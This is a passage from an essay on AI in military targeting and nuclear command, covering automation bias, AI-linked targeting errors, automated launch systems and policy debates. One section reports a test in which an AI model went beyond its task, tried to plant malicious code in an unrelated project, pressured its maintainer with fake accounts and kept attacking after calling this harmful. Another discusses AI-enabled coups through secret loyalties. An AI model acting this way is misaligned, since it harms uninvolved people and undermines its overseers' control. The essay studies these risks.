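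Leaders had this problem long before computers. Truman, for example, got his picture of Hiroshima as a military target from other people. AI could make the problem worse by selecting and interpreting more of the information, and doing it faster.

### How software can shape a decision

Modern sensors produce far more data than anyone can read, so software has to choose what to show. Lattice, a command system from the defence company Anduril, connects thousands of sensors and weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that Lattice filters out what it classes as noise and sends the rest to its intended recipients. Commanders can hardly ask about a report that the software left out, though they can question the ones on the screen.

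Software can also make a weak conclusion look solid. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their doubts or ask where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see what it is based on. After several rounds of summarising, a reader may not know which parts came from a satellite and which from a website. Two reports may also seem to confirm each other when both repeat the same mistake.

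Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. If preparing a strike takes minutes instead of days, people have much less time to notice that something is wrong. An officer who receives hundreds of targets at once may approve them in bulk, with little thought about each one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it has not flagged. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students monitoring instruments during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for students without one. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

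Students are not military officers, but professionals also make these errors. In a 1998 study led by Mosier, professional pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer mistakes.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to warfare in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, but if officers behave similarly, the riskiest period may be when most of them have used a chatbot but few understand how it fails.

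### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was wrong.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the military's usual report format. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

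Unnamed officials caught the error and stopped the operation just before it was due to begin. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which these officials "dug deeper into the report" and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI. By then, the false report had got past the analyst and the commanders who acted on it. The published accounts don't give the officials' rank or explain what made them look, and none credits the boarding team or the aircrews with raising the alarm.

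Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, but the commanders may not have known that a machine was involved. They seem to have trusted the report because it looked like the ones they were used to, so a general warning to be sceptical of AI might not have helped them.

The officials who halted the operation seem to pass the test for restraint, since the boarding would probably have gone ahead without them. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That claim is harder to judge, because China might only have protested. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment.

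The incident supports both sides of the argument about human decisions. People overruled a false AI conclusion even after others had acted on it. But they could do so because the underlying intelligence was still available and they had time to examine it, and a president facing incoming missiles might not have that time. They also seem to have had no standard obligation to check. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026), CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching them.

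A commander might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true warning after learning to distrust digital information. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that AI-aided intelligence had made new missions possible. He also warned that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

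### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility.

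American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", giving it long-term status.

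Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Keating writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises them as flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates this evidence, since AI was only one cause among several.

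David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may not have had a real chance to prevent the attack. Someone who approves a target from old imagery may decide carefully without knowing that the building's use has since changed. Their chance of catching the mistake depends on being able to see the date of the imagery and having time to ask for a newer picture.

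There was little time to check targets that day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets beforehand and shared the work, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school. Still, checking each target for even an hour would have taken more than 1,000 hours, and the cuts had left fewer people to do it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible".

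People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because, by the American account, the CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Analysts working without Maven might therefore not have spared the school. But they could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and a slower campaign might have left more time to find the error.

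Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These changes could help because software can check the date of every image on a list of thousands, while people under pressure may skip some. But a second check against the same outdated database would repeat the mistake, and officers might then be more confident in the target because it had passed.

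*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's earliest use for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The rise does not prove that AI was responsible, since the number and type of strikes also affect how many civilians die. But it is a reason not to assume that better data processing alone protects civilians.

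### Lavender and approval in bulk

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israeli personnel in Gaza had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the army was describing its rules and the sources were describing what happened under pressure. Someone with 20 seconds and no other information can do little to verify a target independently, even if the rules require it.

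### The argument that final approval is empty

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks that agents built on large language models will make the problem worse. These agents can plan a task, use other software or sensors to carry it out, examine the results and try again. She accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces already use them in combat. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon calls for developing agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

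Older systems needed people to specify in advance what to look for, such as a vehicle crossing a line on a map, but an agent can work from a plain instruction. Davidovic imagines a commander who thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent might detect that three cameras had recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and then estimate which truck was most likely to be carrying the hostage.

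Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work:

- Initiative lets an agent send a drone for another look, or decide when to ask a human for help.
- Interpretation lets it resolve conflicts in the evidence, for example when a drone sees four vehicles but an intercepted fuel request implies a different number.
- Goal-directed behaviour lets it break an instruction into smaller tasks and change their order as the situation develops.
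- Dynamic memory lets it carry lessons from earlier steps into later ones.

She argues that agents with these features also make judgments that humans are supposed to make. By the time an officer sees a proposed target, the agent has decided which evidence to collect, which sensor to rely on and how to interpret conflicts between sensors. The officer can still refuse, but has to decide using information shaped by those choices. International talks on autonomous weapons have called for human judgment suited to the context, so Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations now or in the foreseeable future.

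Initiative may be the most important of the four for restraint. In August 1945 the standing order gave nobody a reason to ask Truman about Nagasaki. An AI agent that decides when a question is serious enough for a human could similarly keep a decision from reaching one, even without such an order.

One objection is that human staff do all these things too. An intelligence officer interprets conflicting reports and decides what to pass on, and few people would say this makes the general's decision meaningless. But the general can question the officer, and can often ask someone else who has formed an opinion independently. An AI agent can also answer questions, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the agent reached its conclusion. Asking other copies of the same model may not help, because they may all make the same mistake.

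The case of the Chinese ship partly contradicts her argument. A chatbot had interpreted the intelligence, and officials still rejected its conclusion when they went back to the intelligence themselves. Final approval is therefore meaningless only when the person giving it cannot examine the evidence or has no time to. Both conditions are likely in the fast operations for which militaries want AI agents.

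### The case for AI in early warning

AI could also give duty officers better grounds for doubting an alarm and holding back. Software could compare every warning message with the raw sensor data, as officers had to do in 1979 and 1980, and report any mismatch within seconds. Fatigue and reluctance to contradict a general would not affect these checks.

Using AI to declare that an attack is real would be much riskier, because real attacks are rare. American duty officers held about 1,600 conferences on missile detections in 1979. If software assessed that many events a year and wrongly reported an attack in 0.1 percent of them, it would produce 1.6 false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack were 0.1 percent a year, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be genuine, even if the software never missed one.

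If a second system were just as accurate and made its errors independently, both would give the same false alarm only about 0.0016 times a year, and an alarm from both would have nearly a 40 percent chance of being genuine. The rates are invented, but independence matters this much whenever real attacks are very rare. This is why the military wants confirmation from sensors that work on different principles. An AI that combined satellite and radar data into one assessment could weaken that protection, because a flaw in the model would affect how both are interpreted.

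Developers also have no data from a real nuclear attack to train such a system on. They would have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations, and a real attack might look different. Petrov doubted the alarm in 1983 partly because he thought a war would start with far more than five missiles. A programmer could give software the same rule, but the software would then dismiss a real attack that started small.

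Supporters of AI in early warning mainly hope it would give leaders more time. Faster software cannot shorten the ten minutes or so before radars can confirm the launch of an intercontinental missile, because that delay comes from the missile's flight. It could shorten the time people spend comparing displays and arranging conferences, which took about six minutes in November 1979. For a president with less than ten minutes to decide, even two or three more would be valuable.

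AI might offer more time by using troop movements, intercepted messages and changes at air bases to detect war preparations days in advance. But such warnings don't always encourage restraint. If software had shown General Minter the Soviet preparations in Poland in November 1983, he would have had a more accurate picture and a stronger reason to raise the alert.

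## What changes when software carries out the order

People still have to carry out a leader's order, however much software informs the decision. If software carried out the order instead, nobody after the leader could hold back. The Soviet Union came close to this in the early 1980s when it built Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand.

### Perimeter

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

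Machines therefore determined whether an attack had happened and whether anyone was left in command. The officers in the bunker decided only whether to fire the command rockets, which would fly over the country, radioing launch orders to the missiles.

Most of the finer detail comes from interviews with retired Soviet officers and designers, who disagree on how automatic the system was. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter and said it always needed the people in the bunker. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told the American researcher John Hines in 1992 that in a crisis Perimeter could launch the missiles by itself. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines a year later that his institute had designed a fully automatic version and that the General Staff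 had rejected it.

The reasons for the rejection are less certain than the rejection itself. The most likely is fear of error, since a fully automatic system could turn a technical fault into a war. The Soviet military had reason to worry about this after 1978, when one of its radar sites reported a simulated Chinese attack as a real one.

The officers in the bunker would have had more freedom than a missile crew, because nobody above them would have been alive to overrule them. They would also have known a little more, since they might have felt the explosions. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer there might well refuse to launch, and that he would have refused, because he saw no point in destroying the other half of the world. This is one retired officer's guess about his own behaviour. The officers' judgment would have been most valuable if Perimeter had been triggered by mistake, for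 example by a nuclear accident that also cut the communications link.

### The case for automation

Yarynich also thought Perimeter made the Soviet leaders safer to deal with. Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Nicholas Thompson also interviewed for *Wired* in 2009, agreed, saying the system was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who is sure his country will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

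Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a similar argument in 2019 when they proposed an automated system for the United States. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the command system. Missile submarines would probably survive such an attack, but they would still need an order. Britain handles this problem without automation. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government is gone.

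Automation could also remove the danger that an operator acts without permission. Software would not lose its temper, as Savitsky reportedly did on B-59, or fire because a spy plane was about to get away, as two Soviet generals did in Cuba. This assumes that the software does only what its owners intend.

The third argument is that automation makes threats easier to believe. If two countries can destroy each other, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to take seriously, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an enemy's move automatically. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) explains that the enemy has no reason to test the resolve of a leader who no longer has a choice.

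### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

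The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer "would make the final decision". The third, in October 2024, had 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both nuclear threats.

In the first experiment, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit nuclear threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for using missiles and aircraft from 54 to 45 percent.

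Automation had a less consistent effect, as a comparison of the automated threat with the human-controlled one shows.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |

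In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accident by about 13. About 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the human-controlled one. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent for both threats, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated one. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points.

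Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think Russia was more likely to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can reason with, or may have thought that giving in to a machine would be easier to justify. The experiments did not test either explanation.

The scenario also made automation more convincing than it would be in reality. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article on the same research, acknowledges that a real government would struggle to prove this because it would be unlikely to share its source code. The government would also be tempted to bluff, since a bluff that others believed would bring the same benefit without the risk. The results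 suggest a modest incentive to claim to have such a system and a weaker one to build it.

The incentive may be stronger for some governments. Schwartz and Horowitz point to countries that are losing a conventional war or fear an attack on their leaders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

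### A threat that nobody can withdraw

An automatic threat is believable because nobody can stop the system from carrying it out. This also makes it dangerous, because nobody can stop the system if it acts by mistake. Johnson quotes Schelling's warning that such a device brings war "if the right (or wrong) combination comes up on any given day".

How dangerous this is depends on the trigger. Perimeter would launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The Russian system in the survey would launch when warning sensors detected missiles or aircraft, and such sensors have often been wrong, as Petrov's were in 1983.

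An automatic response can also be a mistake when the information behind it is accurate. When a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba in 1962, Kennedy held back the air strike planned for that case. A machine programmed with the same plan would have attacked. Leaders often don't know what they want to do until the situation they planned for arrives, and an irrevocable system prevents them from changing their minds.

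Schwartz and Horowitz, who found some benefit in automated threats, oppose building the systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. They propose a treaty against automated launch, though they admit that verifying it might be impossible.

### Orders that need many hands

Another objection concerns orders that a leader should not give at all. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

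Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can stop them if enough refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace many of these people, and Davidson and his co-authors identify three resulting dangers. Leaders could make the systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could build in a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

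The history of nuclear crews gives this argument little support, because no crew is known to have refused an order it believed was genuine.

But a missile crew is a poor test of the argument, because it acts within minutes against a distant target it may not know. Soldiers sent against their own people can see the crowd, may have days to think, and often hear what other units are doing. Some have refused to act. In May 1989, for example, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament during a coup attempt in Moscow, which then collapsed.

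These two cases ended differently. The Chinese government imprisoned Xu and sent the army in under other commanders, and the troops killed hundreds of people or more. A refusal protects people only if the leader cannot easily replace the person who refuses, and software would make replacement much easier.

Officers who can refuse a president's unlawful order can also stage a coup against a lawful government, as the plotters of 1991 tried to do. Automation could make such coups harder if it removed force from officers' control and put it under well-designed legal control. It would make things worse if control passed to one person, and a leader planning to seize power would have a strong incentive to arrange that.

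Automating police, drones and ground troops is therefore probably more dangerous than automating nuclear missiles. Leaders rarely have reason to use a nuclear weapon against their own population, and missile crews were never much of an obstacle to an unlawful strike abroad.

### Could an AI operator refuse?

Developers already train language models to refuse some harmful requests, so in principle they could train a military system to refuse an order to carry out an unlawful attack.

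Such a system would differ from a human crew because its copies would tend to give the same answer. Suppose each of the ten officers who control a missile squadron had an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. At least two of the five crews, enough to launch, would still turn their keys about 1.5 percent of the time. Ten copies of a model with the same refusal rate, all reaching the same decision, would launch 20 percent of the time. If the refusal rate were only 20 percent, the copies would launch less often than the humans, 80 percent of the time compared with about 94 percent. This is because two willing crews can launch even when the other three refuse, so refusals prevent a launch more often when everyone refuses together. Real officers would influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller.

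It is also uncertain whether a model would actually refuse when it says it should. The best evidence comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had allowed internet access and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and nobody was harmed.

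Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack in a simulation. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In separate runs, they asked the model whether attacking would be harmful. After about four additions, it usually said yes, and that the attack was outside its task. Yet it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 additions.

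When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still too many, but evidence that it would hurt someone had not stopped the model at all. An operator like this might reliably obey an order to stand down, but it would do little to protect against a leader who gave the wrong order.

The model often justified its attacks by deciding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. This would be a serious fault in a launch system, which would spend nearly all its time on exercises. The system might carry out a mistaken order because it took it for a drill, or ignore a genuine one for the same reason.

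The finding has limits. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the questions came in separate runs, so the model did not necessarily recognise the harm and then attack anyway. The replays were simulations, and the model may have partly realised this, but it had behaved the same way when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did much better, though perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested.

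The results show that asking a model what it would do is a poor way to find out. Milgram's experiments on obedience showed that people also fail to act as they say they will, so the results do not prove that a human operator would be more likely to refuse.

### The supplier as a new link

If a model's training affects what it will refuse to do, the company that trains it becomes part of the chain of command. A missile manufacturer has little say over when the military fires its missiles, but an AI company can influence how its model responds to an order, and can forbid some uses in its contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much of this power a supplier may keep.

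Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's current name for the Secretary of Defense), told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its models a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered their removal within 180 days.

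On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the decision, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. According to Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), the government's case was that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

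On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objects that the Pentagon gave it no notice or chance to respond, and that the ruling conflicts with an August decision by a federal court in California, which found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that others could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three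 major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

The government's strongest argument is that Anthropic's executives are unelected, and that a company able to change or disable a model during a war would have a veto that no law gives it. Critics made the same point about Milley. The objection is weaker against conditions that a company states openly before it signs a contract, because the Pentagon can reject them and buy elsewhere. A company that declines to sell something is also not obstructing an order. Anthropic has a stronger case about the punishment than about the contract, since the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without declaring it a security risk.

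The dispute was not about nuclear launch, although a system that launched missiles without a human decision would presumably count as lethal autonomous warfare. There is no evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped a particular use of force, so it does not pass the test for restraint. It resembles Truman's refusal in 1948 to hand over the atomic bombs, which made a later attack harder to begin. But Truman controlled the whole American stockpile. Anthropic is one of several companies that can build such models, so its refusal will keep AI out of autonomous weapons only if the others refuse too.

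## Which links should keep human judgment

Only governments can set rules that apply to every AI supplier. Several have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises are clearer about the leader's decision than about the people who act before and after it.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping called for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording of China's state news agency. Shanahan points out that the statement is nonbinding. It also covers only authorization, so a country could automate its early warning, target lists and missile crews and still comply.

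The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a 2022 paper for a UN conference. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. As written, this covers the chain of command from warning to the crews, as does the US pledge in that year's Nuclear Posture Review. The US pledge also covers decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it is the only one that clearly applies to stopping an attack. Britain has also promised "human political control", which leaves open how much software may do below the prime minister.

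In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin lists statements from four of the nine nuclear-armed states promising human control, though he doubts how far these promises reach. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor built Perimeter, is not among the four. The United States tried to spread the idea through the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI. Shanahan notes that a draft contained the promise, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

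Congress has addressed the last link in the chain of command. Under the 2025 defense act, AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities" or the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The same section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, supports AI that could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It is a statement of policy with no penalty. It protects human action among missile crews, where the record of restraint is weakest, but encourages AI in early warning, where officers have repeatedly caught mistakes.

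The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force with autonomous weapons. The directive has never clearly defined that phrase, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon either. The Pentagon can also waive parts of the directive. Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA, signed on 18 December 2025 (FAS, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*), concerns notification of such waivers (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

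Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also write the directive's phrase about human judgment into law. Systems would have to record how they selected targets and give operators a way to intervene. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which NORAD did not do for its equipment errors until June 1980. But the office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

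The committee's ban covers authorization. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Read narrowly, the committee's ban would also not stop software from carrying out a launch the president had ordered. Another Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid using AI "to execute the launch or detonation", which comes closer to protecting the crews' role.

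None of this was settled by late October. The full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging Congress to include guardrails.

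The United Nations debate covers autonomous weapons of all kinds. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a large majority of the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, supported a resolution on these weapons. Separate UN talks ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

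### The argument over early warning

Hardly anyone in this debate wants software to order a launch. The disagreement is about the other links. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Washington think tank CSIS, consultancy head Sarah Mineiro argued for AI across "just about the entire" nuclear command system, except for automatic release of the weapons. She admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued against her.

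Mineiro made the usual argument for using AI in early warning, that faster processing would give the president more time to think. She also said missile-warning systems already use AI.

Scharre replied that a system with no real nuclear war to learn from might work perfectly in peacetime, earn its users' trust and then fail in the first real crisis. His example was the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were nominally in control but did not understand what the automation was doing. An enemy could also corrupt the training data in a way that no test reveals.

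They may both be right, but about different tasks. Calculating where a missile will land has a correct answer, and developers can check the software against missile tests. Whether five missiles mean war is a different kind of question, which Petrov answered in 1983 partly from what he knew about American strategy and the faults of his own equipment.

Lin claims that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. That depends on where the AI got its data. With direct lines to the sensors, like those the officers used, it could have found the mistake, but neither an AI nor a person could have found it from NORAD's displays alone.

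The best arrangement would therefore let software track and classify missiles, and also give the duty officers sensor data that the software has not processed. This would keep most of the speed Mineiro wants, though officers would still need a few minutes to compare that data with the software's output.

A government could also reduce the pressure to decide quickly. Lin observes that a president would have less reason to launch on a warning if the country had no missiles in silos, where an enemy could destroy them on the ground. But the 2026 defense act made permanent the requirement to deploy at least 400 of these missiles, which earlier acts had renewed each year.

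### The argument over planning

Lin offers six tests for whether a use of AI in the nuclear forces is relatively safe:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Industry already does something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to check it against.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Someone could contain the worst results of a failure.

Lin does not add these criteria up to a score, but he thinks a use is safer the more of them it meets. Predicting which missile parts will fail does well on most of them. Choosing targets during a war does badly, because nobody has time to check the choices. Choosing targets years ahead is safer by this reasoning, since planners have time to review each one. Lin thinks AI is less suited to recommending what a president should do, because that has no clear right answer.

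Others are more worried about planning. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of both war plans and the decisions based on them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's text of his remarks, quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

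The history of 1945 supports Kimball here. The Target Committee finished its main work more than two months before Hiroshima, which left plenty of time for review. Yet Stimson apparently never learned that the committee had decided to ignore the factories, and Truman thought the target was military. Time for review does little good unless someone with the power to change the plan reads a frank account of what it will do. Stimson did examine one target, Kyoto, closely, and he saved it. AI could help with planning if it made frank accounts easier to produce, but it could also produce so many options that leaders read only the summaries.

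### Finding out where the AI is

It is hard to establish how much AI the nuclear forces use. Mineiro said in January 2025 that AI was already present throughout them. Eight months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into nuclear command. Much of the difference may come from Mineiro's use of a legal definition of AI that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work, although work continues on AI to protect nuclear communications from hackers.

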